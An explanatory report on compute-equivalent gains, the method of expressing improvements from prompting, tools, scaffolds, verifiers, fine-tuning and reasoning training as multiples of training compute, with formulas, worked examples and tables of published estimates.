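# Compute-equivalent gains: measuring reasoning training, tools and scaffolds in units of training compute

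## Training compute, post-training and the need for a common unit

A large language model gets much of its ability from one very expensive stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers, training it to reason step by step, connecting it to a web browser, or running it inside a program that keeps it working on a long task. These improvements are hard to compare with one another, and even harder to compare with the improvement from training a bigger model. A compute-equivalent gain is an attempt at a common measure. It is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same result without the improvement. If a browser raises a model's score on a test as much as five times the training compute would have, the gain on that test is 5.

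*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure to inform forecasting and governance. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but many people can afford to fine-tune one or write a program around it, so it matters how much these cheap additions can improve a model.

### Compute, loss and scaling

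Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. The usual estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, the words or word fragments it trains on. The six comes from counting. To make a prediction, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, which makes six operations in all. GPT-3, the model OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The formula is rough (it ignores some costs that grow with the length of the text), but the comparisons here are between models that differ by factors of five or fifty, and it is good enough for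 those.

Most of that compute goes into pretraining. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the procedure. The parameters start at random values. The model receives a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program computes a penalty of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 1 bit, and a probability of one eighth gives 3 bits. The loss is the average penalty per token, and in this report pretraining loss means the loss on text the model has not seen. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of $2^3 = 8$, the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

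The penalty is also the number of bits an ideal encoder would need to store the token, given the model's predictions, so a better predictor is a better compressor. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) builds on this equivalence. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

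Loss falls in a regular way as compute grows, and researchers call the fitted curves scaling laws. A common form is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove, because text is not fully predictable. With an exponent $\alpha$ of 0.05, to take an illustrative value, ten times the compute removes about 11 percent of the remaining reducible loss, and the next factor of ten removes 11 percent of what is left after that. Progress comes with each multiplication of compute, which is why it is natural to state a gain as a ratio and not as a number of operations. The curve also presupposes that the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more text. Within those limits it is a working tool: Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss can forecast how strong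 a model will be after pretraining.

People use models to solve problems, and researchers measure how well models do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Benchmark scores also tend to improve with compute, but less evenly than loss does. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical relationship as roughly S-shaped. Scores stay near zero, or near the level of guessing, while the test is too hard, then climb, then flatten out when the test becomes too easy. Two models of very different ability can get the same score if the test is too hard or too easy for both, so a benchmark is only informative about models in its middle range.

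### From a text predictor to an agent

Pretraining taught GPT-3 to continue text. Given a question, it might produce more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training data. OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT by first fine-tuning it on examples of people following instructions. OpenAI also trained a reward model to predict which of several answers people would prefer, then trained the language model further to produce answers that the reward model rated highly. Davidson and colleagues estimate that all this took about 0.31 percent of the compute used for pretraining.

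Reasoning training came after GPT-3. In this training, a model receives problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises or coding tasks, and writes out a chain of thought and then an answer. Reinforcement learning, which trains by reward instead of by example, makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, had roughly the same pretraining loss as the company's earlier GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

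A developer can then put the finished model inside a scaffold. AutoGPT, a program that became popular in the spring of 2023, did this with GPT-4 without changing the model's parameters. It gave GPT-4 access to the internet and repeatedly prompted it to break a goal into sub-tasks, put them in order, store them in a memory and carry them out.

### Five families of enhancement, and two kinds of cost

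Davidson and colleagues sort post-training enhancements into five families.

Tool enhancements connect the model to other software. OpenAI built WebGPT by giving GPT-3 a web browser and fine-tuning the model on recordings of people using the browser to answer questions.

Prompting enhancements change only the text given to the model. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user includes a few worked examples with the reasoning written out, and the model then writes out its own reasoning before it answers.

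Scaffolding includes programs like AutoGPT. A more elaborate example, Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), has the model try many possible courses of action on a task, for instance by running the code it has written, and then explore the most promising ones further.

A fourth family of methods selects one answer from several. For one set of mathematical word problems, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model as a "verifier" that estimates how likely a solution is to be correct. The original model writes 100 solutions to each problem, the verifier rates them, and the system submits the highest-rated one.

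Data enhancements improve the data used for fine-tuning. In one case, a model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, and researchers ran the solutions and fine-tuned the model on the ones that worked.

These categories overlap. For example, scaffolds often generate several candidate answers and choose among them. Reasoning training, which became prominent only after the survey, does not fit neatly into any category because it is fine-tuning on a special sort of data but also leads the model to write much more each time someone uses it.

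That last point matters because developers pay for enhancements in two ways. Fine-tuning is a one-time cost. Longer answers and repeated attempts add inference compute, and somebody pays for it at every use. Davidson and colleagues estimate both:

| Enhancement | Family | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference compute, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Tools | about 0.01% | 1 |
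| Chain-of-thought prompting | Prompting | none | up to 10 |
| LATS, on a coding benchmark | Scaffolds | none | about 80 |
| Verifier with 100 candidates | Choice among answers | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Self-written coding puzzles | Fine-tuning data | about 0.04% | 1 |

The WebGPT figure shows how Davidson and colleagues estimate the one-time compute. They assume 800 tokens for each of OpenAI's 6,209 demonstrations and two to five passes through the set, which comes to between 10 and 25 million tokens. Pretraining used 300 billion. The model is the same size in both cases, so the parameter count cancels out of $6ND$ and the ratio of compute equals the ratio of tokens. The 1 in the last column is harder to accept, since a model with a browser has to process the pages it opens as well as the question.

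Across the survey, the one-time cost of an enhancement is typically below 1 percent of the cost of pretraining. Whether this or the cost per answer matters more depends on who is paying. A 200-fold increase in the cost per answer matters little to someone who wants to show once that a model can do a dangerous thing, but it would be a major concern for a company that serves millions of users. A compute-equivalent gain includes neither cost, so two enhancements can have the same gain even if one adds nothing to the cost of running the model and the other multiplies it by 200.

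### Why training compute became the unit

If one technique adds ten points to a model's score on a mathematics test and another adds ten points on a factual quiz, the scores alone do not show which improvement is bigger. The quiz may be a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25 percent. The mathematics problems may all be of similar difficulty, so that a slightly better model solves many more of them. Some tests report perplexity instead of points.

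Davidson and colleagues chose training compute as the common unit because more of it improves performance on a very wide range of tasks. For any test in its informative range, one can plot a baseline curve of score against training compute for models without the enhancement, then read off how much more compute they would have needed to gain the same points. If ten more points would take ten times the compute on the mathematics test but only three times on the quiz, the two techniques have gains of 10 and 3, even though each adds ten points.

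A compute-equivalent gain on one test can overstate how much an enhancement improves a model overall, because extra pretraining tends to help with nearly everything, while many enhancements help in one domain. A calculator might improve a model's arithmetic as much as five times the training compute would, but not improve its translation at all. The gain of 5 on the arithmetic test would not make the model as useful overall as one trained with five times the compute.

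A closely related idea, effective compute, extends the unit from single techniques to progress in general. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains it as physical training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor for better algorithms and data. If this year's methods need a quarter of the compute that older methods needed for the same result, then a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP counts as $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP with the older methods. A compute-equivalent gain from post-training would be one more factor in the product. A single efficiency factor works only if it is the same at every scale, which is not always true. Epoch AI cites experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at $10^{15}$ FLOP to 26-fold at $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. A more basic problem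 for post-training is that companies publish so little about the compute they use for it that Epoch AI sees no reliable way to work out a trend.

The capability index approaches the problem from the side of the scores. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single number per model, with a method borrowed from educational testing, where students who sat different exams also need a common scale. The formula for the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

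$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is now the model's capability and not compute, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is a slope for how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. A statistical procedure estimates all three sets of numbers together, and Epoch AI then fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The slopes show what is wrong with counting points. Going from 140 to 150 on the index takes a model from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 25 to 72 percent on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, although the two benchmarks have the same estimated difficulty.

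The case for a single number is that models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. That is high but well short of 1, and Ho and colleagues concede that one number cannot fully capture what a model can do. In their data, several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Researchers fit the index without using training compute, so they can plot it against compute without having assumed how the two are related.

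OpenAI's own models show why the conversion is worth worrying about. Lorica gives the capability scores of GPT-4o and o3 as 127 and 149, apparently on Epoch AI's scale, which is slightly more than the distance between its two anchor models. Yet the two had about the same pretraining loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in that loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. (Pretraining has since picked up again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find OpenAI's loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.)

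One can use a baseline curve to estimate how much more pretraining would have raised GPT-4o to 149, and treat that amount as the gain from everything that separates it from o3. The calculation produces a number whether or not the two are really equivalent. If they are, a model with that much more pretraining and a model with the better post-training should perform similarly on tasks that weren't used in the conversion, and the factor should help predict what happens when a developer combines the two. If not, the factor describes only one test and one family of models, and multiplying it into a forecast or a safety threshold would be a mistake.

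## What a compute-equivalent gain is and how it is calculated

Davidson and colleagues define the gain by a procedure. It starts from a model trained with compute $C$, an enhancement, and a test.

1. Measure the score $p$ of the model without the enhancement. The developer should have trained it compute-optimally, so that no smaller amount of compute would have produced the same score.
2. Measure the score $p^*$ that a model trained with the same compute reaches with the enhancement.
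3. Estimate $C'$, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would score $p^*$, again with optimal training.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

Estimating $C'$ is the hard part, since usually nobody has trained that model. If $f$ is the baseline curve, so that $f(C)$ is the score of a plain model trained with compute $C$, then $C'$ is the amount of compute at which the curve reaches $p^*$. In symbols that is $f^{-1}(p^*)$, and the definition becomes

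$$\text{gain} = \frac{f^{-1}(p^*)}{C}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP scores 40 percent, and that plain models gain 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. An enhancement lifts the model to 55 percent. Pretraining would need one and a half tenfold increases to do the same, so the gain is $10^{1.5}$, or about 32. More generally, if the baseline is a straight line against the logarithm of compute, with a slope of $b$ points per tenfold, then an enhancement that adds $\Delta$ points has

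$$\text{gain} = 10^{\Delta / b}$$

An enhancement can also lower a model's score. If the score drops by 3 points, the gain is $10^{-0.3}$, about 0.5, and the enhanced model does only as well as a plain one trained with half the compute.

### Finding the matching compute

To estimate a gain most cautiously, Davidson and colleagues search published results for a small model with the enhancement that outscores a larger model without it. Suppose the small model was trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP and scores 52 percent, while the larger one was trained with $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and scores 50 percent. A plain model would need more than $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to reach 52 percent, so the gain is more than 20. This method needs no curve and assumes only that plain models keep getting better with compute. The bound may be far too low, though, because developers train a family of models at a few widely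 spaced sizes and the method can only give the ratio between two of them.

If the larger model wins by a small margin, Davidson and colleagues take the ratio as a rough point estimate. If several pairs qualify on the same benchmark, they generally keep the largest ratio. That makes sense if the gain is the same at every model size, since the highest of several lower bounds is then the most informative. If the gain varies with size, this rule selects the size at which the enhancement looks most effective.

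With scores for plain models at three or more scales, one can instead fit a straight line of score against log compute and read off $C'$, as in the example above. This gives an actual estimate, but the line keeps rising past 100 percent, so it must be wrong somewhere near the top of the test.

A sigmoid, the same S-shaped formula as in the capability index, avoids that. Here $\log_{10} C$ takes the place of the model's capability, and $k$ is the slope. For a model that starts on the curve at $p$, the gain follows from

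$$\log_{10}(\text{gain}) = \frac{1}{k}\left[\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

Epoch AI used a sigmoid curve to estimate what reasoning training had added to OpenAI's models. It fitted the curve to non-reasoning models from one family, then chose a reasoning model and its likely non-reasoning counterpart. It used the curve to convert the reasoning model's score into compute, and divided that by the counterpart's compute.

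The choice between line and sigmoid matters little in the middle of a test and a great deal near the top. Take a sigmoid that passes through 40 percent with the same slope as the line in the example. The rise from 40 to 55 percent then has a gain of about 28 instead of 32. A rise from 90 to 95 percent, however, has a gain of 3 on the line and 62 on the sigmoid. Few plain models score that high on a test where the enhancement still makes a difference, so there is often little data with which to choose. (On a multiple-choice test the simple sigmoid also needs adjusting at the bottom, because a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right.)

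### What a flat baseline does to the number

Suppose the enhancement in the example still lifts the model from 40 to 55 percent, but plain models gain only 5 points per tenfold increase in compute. The compute-equivalent gain is now $10^{15/5}$, or 1,000. The enhanced model is no better than before, and the gain rises from 32 to 1,000 only because more pretraining now improves scores on this test by less.

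As the slope approaches zero, the gain grows without limit, and so does its error. If the fitted slope could be wrong by 2 points in either direction, a slope of 10 gives a gain between 18 and 75, while a slope of 5 gives a gain between about 140 and 100,000. The largest gains therefore tend to be the least certain, and a gain of 1,000 is hard to interpret without the slope. Davidson and colleagues fitted a line to the scores of Minerva, a Google model specialised in mathematics, and obtained one gain of 1.2 million, which they considered implausible.

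Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers are more likely to compare their method with a larger model when the comparison makes the method look good. Published comparisons may therefore favour tests on which scaling does little, because a method looks best against a larger model on those tests.

Pretraining loss is a smoother measure than a test score, but it doesn't escape the problem. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, wanted to know how much compute developers waste when documents recur in the training text. They trained six small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on text without deliberate repeats and fitted the baseline

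$$L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 \times 10^5 \, C^{-0.317}$$

Writing $E$ for the floor of 2.365, $K$ for the coefficient and $\gamma$ for the exponent, the compute that matches a loss $L$ is

$$C' = \left(\frac{K}{L - E}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

They then trained models of the same sizes with a tenth of the tokens coming from repeated documents. At the most damaging number of repeats, the loss was only 2 to 4 percent higher, but the gains were between 0.81 and 0.67, meaning that a fifth to a third of the compute was wasted. A small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute because loss falls slowly as compute increases.

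The gain depends on the exponent, just as it depends on the slope when calculated from test scores. With an exponent of 0.317, an improvement that removes a tenth of the reducible loss (the part above the floor) has a gain of 1.4. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted to their own small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the gain is 3.1. The gain also depends on the floor, because $C'$ goes to infinity as $L$ approaches it. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted three parameters to six training runs, and they trust the overall pattern more than the exact values.

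### Compute matched and compute saved

A compute-equivalent gain can measure how much more compute a plain model would need to match the enhanced one, as in the four steps, or how much less compute an enhanced model would need to match the plain one. Davidson and colleagues regard both definitions as valid. Gundlach and colleagues use the second, so a gain of 5 at compute $C$ means that the better method reaches the same performance with $C/5$.

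The compute matched and the compute saved can differ. Let $x = \log_{10}(C/10^{24})$, so that $x$ is 0 at $10^{24}$ FLOP and rises by 1 with each tenfold increase. Suppose plain models score $40 + 10x$ and enhanced models score $50 + 15x$, so the enhancement helps larger models more. At $x = 0$, the enhanced model scores 50. A plain model reaches 50 at $x = 1$, so the compute matched is a factor of 10. The plain model scores 40 at $x = 0$. An enhanced model reaches 40 at $x = -2/3$, so the compute saved is a factor of $10^{2/3}$, or about 4.6.

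| Training compute | Plain score | Enhanced score | Compute matched | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | 40 | 50 | 10 | 4.6 |
| $10^{25}$ | 50 | 65 | 32 | 10 |
| $10^{26}$ | 60 | 80 | 100 | 22 |

The 10 appears twice because both uses compare the same two models, an enhanced one trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP and a plain one trained with $10^{25}$, which both score 50. Matching the enhanced model's score without the enhancement takes 10 times its compute, and matching the plain model's score with the enhancement takes a tenth of the plain model's compute.

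When the plain and enhanced results both follow straight lines in log compute, and the enhancement adds $\Delta$ points at some amount of compute, the compute matched is $10^{\Delta/b}$ and the compute saved is $10^{\Delta/b^*}$, where $b$ is the slope of the plain line and $b^*$ is the slope of the enhanced line. Where $\Delta$ is not zero, the two agree only if the lines are parallel, and the gain is then the same at every scale. For a sigmoid, the equivalent condition is that the enhancement shifts the whole curve sideways by a fixed distance.

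Someone who wants to know how good an existing model could become needs the compute matched, while a regulator who worries about any model that scores 40 percent needs the compute saved. Plain models reach 40 percent at $10^{24}$ FLOP, so enhanced models reach it at $10^{24}/4.6$, or about $2.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. If the regulator divided by 10, the compute matched, the limit would be $10^{23}$ FLOP. Enhanced models score only 35 percent at that level of compute, so the rule would cover models that score below 40 percent.

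Estimates of progress over time involve the same choice. Ho and colleagues estimated both how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls and how fast capability rises for a given amount of compute. They found that the compute needed fell 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but they consider this comparison quite unreliable. They measured the rise in capability in points on their index, and converting those points into compute again requires a baseline curve.

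### What the calculation assumes

The definition requires compute-optimal models, but real models often aren't compute-optimal. If a developer trains the larger plain model on too little text for its size, that model scores lower than its compute should allow, and the estimated gain is too high. Davidson and colleagues think this inflated their estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, because the largest model in the comparison was undertrained. Gundlach and colleagues compared two recipes for dividing compute between parameters and text, one from 2020 and its correction from 2022. At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the older recipe needs about 3.7 times as much compute for the same loss. If a researcher compares a small, well-trained enhanced model with a large plain one built to the older recipe, a true gain of 5 could look like 18.

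The optimal model for a given training budget also depends on how people will use it. The usual recipes minimise loss for that budget and ignore the compute needed to answer questions. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that if a system will write many answers to each question, it is better to train a smaller model on more text than those recipes recommend. The best plain model and the best enhanced model for the same $C$ may therefore differ. Researchers usually apply the enhancement to a model trained for ordinary use, which probably understates the gain from methods that rely on repeated attempts.

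The baseline curve is also fitted to one family of models, and families are small. Epoch AI could not fit a good curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok because there were too few models, and it had no compute estimates for Gemini. Even within one company's series, newer models benefit from better pretraining methods as well as more compute. Suppose each generation uses ten times the compute of the last, which adds 10 points, and better methods add another 5. A line through the models will have a slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the lift from 40 to 55 percent will count as a gain of 10 instead of 32. Epoch AI warns that it could therefore underestimate what reasoning training adds.

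Inverting the curve also requires that it rise throughout. Otherwise a score may correspond to several amounts of compute, or to none. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that larger plain pretrained models often score below smaller ones, while the best scores after post-training rise much more steadily with compute. But the calculation needs a curve for models without the enhancement, and the steadier curve already includes many enhancements. If the fitted line slopes downward, $b$ is negative and the formula turns an improvement into a gain below 1. Davidson and colleagues got a gain of 0.05 this way for chain-of-thought prompting on one set of mathematics questions, and they call the figure meaningless.

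A large gain may correspond to a plain model that nobody could train. If an enhancement gives a model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP a gain of 1,000, the equivalent plain model would need $10^{29}$ FLOP. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, its training text would grow from about 18 trillion tokens to about 580 trillion. Chudnovsky and colleagues consider the high-quality public text used for frontier models already exhausted, and their experiments show that repeating text can make a model deviate from the baseline curve. Epoch AI makes a similar point about very large gains, adding that text written by models could fill the gap but would probably change how performance scales. In such cases the gain of 1,000 is an extrapolation from smaller models, and no experiment could check it with existing data. Some agent tasks have no baseline to extrapolate, because a bare model of any size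 fails at them.

### Intrinsic performance, effective compute and better pretraining

The idea of measuring performance in compute is older than the compute-equivalent gain. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) used it for video games because it can be hard to fit a simple law to their scores. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent gets one point for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of 10 for finishing the level. Reaching an average of 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but going from there to 15 or 20 takes little more skill, so the score rises unevenly as training continues.

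Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the minimum compute needed to train a model of any size in the same family to that score, or $f^{-1}(p)$ in the notation used here. Any two scoring systems that rank agents in the same order give the same intrinsic performance, so the game's particular points system doesn't affect the result. For the best model at each budget, intrinsic performance equals the compute spent, by definition. For models that are too large or too small for their budget, it is lower than the compute spent. Hilton and colleagues could then study how the best model size grows with compute.

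A compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the enhanced model's intrinsic performance, $f^{-1}(p^*)$, to the plain model's, $f^{-1}(p)$, both measured in compute. The denominator equals the plain model's actual training compute, $C$, only if that model lies on the baseline curve. Suppose a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP scores 35 percent where the curve predicts 40, and an enhancement lifts it to 50. Dividing the enhanced model's intrinsic performance by the plain model's actual compute gives a gain of 10, while dividing by the plain model's intrinsic performance gives 32. The first figure compares the enhanced model with what a good developer could have achieved with the same compute, and the second isolates the effect of the enhancement on this particular model.

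Effective compute is also an amount of compute, so calculating it requires the gain measured as compute matched. In the table above, an enhanced model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP scores 50, the same as a plain model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP, so its effective compute is $10^{25}$ FLOP. Multiplying its training compute by the saving of 4.6 would instead give $4.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which predicts a score of 47.

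Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can save a lot of compute with little or no gain at the frontier. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance for about 3 percent of the training compute, a saving of more than thirtyfold. But a developer whose largest model took $10^{25}$ FLOP to train can't use distillation to make another model of that size perform as if it had taken thirty times as much compute, because there is no better teacher to learn from.

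Researchers also use the term compute-equivalent gain for improvements to pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A newer activation function (the non-linear operation inside each layer) had a gain of 1.17, and moving a normalisation step earlier in each layer had a gain of 1.87. This experiment is cleaner than most on post-training because researchers can train both versions at the sizes they want to compare and plot both curves.

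Pretraining loss can measure gains from pretraining improvements but not from post-training ones, because developers measure it before post-training begins. Every post-training enhancement would therefore have a gain of exactly 1. Researchers have to use performance on tasks instead, despite the problems with test scores. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which covers both kinds of improvement, finds no work that gives the gain from reasoning training as a clean function of compute, although such work exists for pretraining loss.

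Whether there seems to be any progress can depend on the choice of reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only part of their network for each token. The gain of these models over the older LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while their gain over ordinary Transformers, which also improve with size, stays at 2.

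Better pretraining can shrink a post-training gain in the same way. If a new method raises the plain model in the first example from 40 to 45 percent, and the enhancement still takes it to 55, the gain falls from 32 to 10 even though the final system performs the same.

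## Estimates for prompting, fine-tuning, tool use and answer selection

In the survey that introduced the measure, Davidson and colleagues calculated gains from published scores and ran no experiments of their own. They covered fourteen examples of post-training enhancements, using one paper for each. Most of the gains are above 5 and many are above 20. In a short summary of the work, they give 5 to 30 as the typical range on the tests relevant to each technique.

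Most of the figures are ratios of training compute between two models from one published series, so the same few numbers recur. Google trained its PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, on the same amount of text. A technique that lets a smaller PaLM match the largest one therefore has a gain of about 67 for the 8-billion-parameter model or 9 for the 62-billion-parameter model. In OpenAI's GPT-3 series, the usual ratios are 13, 26 and 130. A gain "above 26" means that, with the technique, a GPT-3 model with between 6 and 7 billion parameters outscored the 175-billion-parameter model.

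### Tools and retrieval

Meta's researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with between 6 and 7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. Where a tool would help, the model writes a call to it in the middle of its text, a program runs the call and inserts the result, and the model continues. Toolformer outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain is above 20. On question answering, Toolformer beat OPT-66B, an older Meta model trained with about 7 times as much compute, for a gain above 7. Access to the translation system did not significantly improve translation.

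The gain of 13 for WebGPT, the version of GPT-3 with a web browser, measures the effect of extra browsing demonstrations, not of the browser itself. OpenAI gave models of several sizes the browser and fine-tuned them on different numbers of demonstrations. Eight times as many demonstrations improved the answers more than moving from the 13-billion-parameter model to the 175-billion one. The effect of the browser is included in a comparison on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A 760-million-parameter model improved more from browsing combined with choosing the best of several answers than from growing to 175 billion parameters, which gives a gain above 220. But larger models of that period tended to repeat the misconceptions more often, so extra pretraining was a weak baseline.

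DeepMind's RETRO method also lets a model look up text, but without operating a browser. It searches a database of short passages for those most similar to what the model has just read, and the model uses them to predict what comes next. DeepMind added retrieval to already trained models with a little fine-tuning. On Wikitext103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a model with 172 million parameters and retrieval predicted the text better than a plain model with 7.5 billion, a gain of 43. On ordinary web text the gains were 8 and 17, depending on the size of the model, and on two other datasets there was almost no improvement. Part of this spread may be because retrieval only helps when the database holds something relevant, and copies and paraphrases of Wikipedia are common on the web.

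### Examples, written reasoning and verifiers

In few-shot prompting, the user places several solved examples before the new question. The examples show the model what kind of answer to give, without changing the model itself. The compute-equivalent gain was above 26 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, but only about 2 on a test of physical common sense and another of conversational question answering.

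Chain-of-thought prompting adds written reasoning to those examples. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters would have, for a gain of about 9. The gain was the same on a test of reasoning about sports. On a task that involves joining letters from several words, it improved the smallest PaLM more than scaling up to the largest would have, so the gain was above 67. Improvements were smaller on other tests.

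The verifier estimate also comes from GSM8K. OpenAI trained the verifier on 100 attempts at each of 7,500 problems, each labeled by whether it reached the right answer. With this verifier choosing among 100 new attempts, a 6-billion-parameter model beat a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to write correct solutions. The compute-equivalent gain was above 26. Compute per use rises about 200-fold because the system writes 100 solutions and the verifier reads each one.

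Training a verifier on final answers has a weakness, since a solution with faulty reasoning can reach the right answer by luck. In a later experiment, OpenAI had people mark each step of the training solutions and trained the verifier to predict those marks. Accuracy rose by about 8 points over a verifier trained on final answers. To convert this into compute, Davidson and colleagues used a larger model from the same paper, with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute, which scored 72 percent where the smaller one scored 52. If 20 points correspond to a factor of 200 and scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then 8 points correspond to

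$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

The line runs through only two points, so the data can't show whether the relationship is a straight line. The compute figure also leaves out the labour of marking 800,000 steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

### Fine-tuning

OpenAI asked people to compare answers from InstructGPT models of different sizes. Fine-tuning on demonstrations increased the share of preferred answers by more than a 30-fold increase in model size would have. Reinforcement learning then increased it by more than a further 130-fold increase in size would have. Davidson and colleagues multiplied these two figures to get a gain above 3,900. They call this measure overly optimistic because OpenAI had trained the model to please this kind of rater. InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3 on many other language tests. But on TruthfulQA and two summarisation tests, the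 1.3-billion-parameter version beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, for a gain above 130.

Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers. The researchers kept the notation in formulas, much of which the usual text cleaning removes. The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Microsoft made Orca by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model on detailed explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests.

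In the table, one-time compute is a share of pretraining compute, and compute per use is a multiple of the compute per use without the technique.

| Technique | Task | Gain | One-time cost | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Facts, mathematics, dates | above 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT, 8 times the demonstrations | Long answers to questions | about 13 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Text retrieval | Predicting Wikipedia text | 43 | below 3.3% | below 1.1 |
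| Few-shot prompting | Language understanding | above 26 | none | 5 to 50 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Grade-school mathematics | about 9 | none | up to 10 |
| Verifier | Grade-school mathematics | above 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Verifier with marked steps | Competition mathematics | about 8 | 0.001% | 1 |
| InstructGPT | Preference of raters | above 3,900 | 0.31% | 1 |
| Minerva | Competition mathematics | above 67 | 10% | 1 |
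| Orca | Broad range of tests | about 10 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Self-written coding puzzles | Coding puzzles | above 22 | 0.04% | 1 |

The 1 for the verifier with marked steps is relative to a system that already writes many solutions and rates them. (The survey also has a gain above 10 for an agent on a coding benchmark and one of about 6 for the way DeepMind's AlphaCode picks which programs to submit.)

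### Why the same technique gets such different numbers

In their analysis of Minerva, Davidson and colleagues also fitted straight lines to PaLM's scores, which gave estimates instead of lower bounds. OCWCourses consists of university science problems, and MMLU-STEM consists of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. In majority voting, the model writes many solutions and submits the most common answer.

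| Test | Gain from fine-tuning alone | Gain with majority voting as well |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1.2 million |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 |

The fine-tuning is the same in every row. The slope of plain PaLM's baseline differs most, and it is very shallow on the hardest problems. When the baseline is a straight line, the points added are proportional to the logarithm of the gain. The base-10 logarithms of 1,700 and 1.2 million are 3.2 and 6.1, so adding majority voting less than doubled the improvement on MATH while raising the compute-equivalent gain 700-fold.

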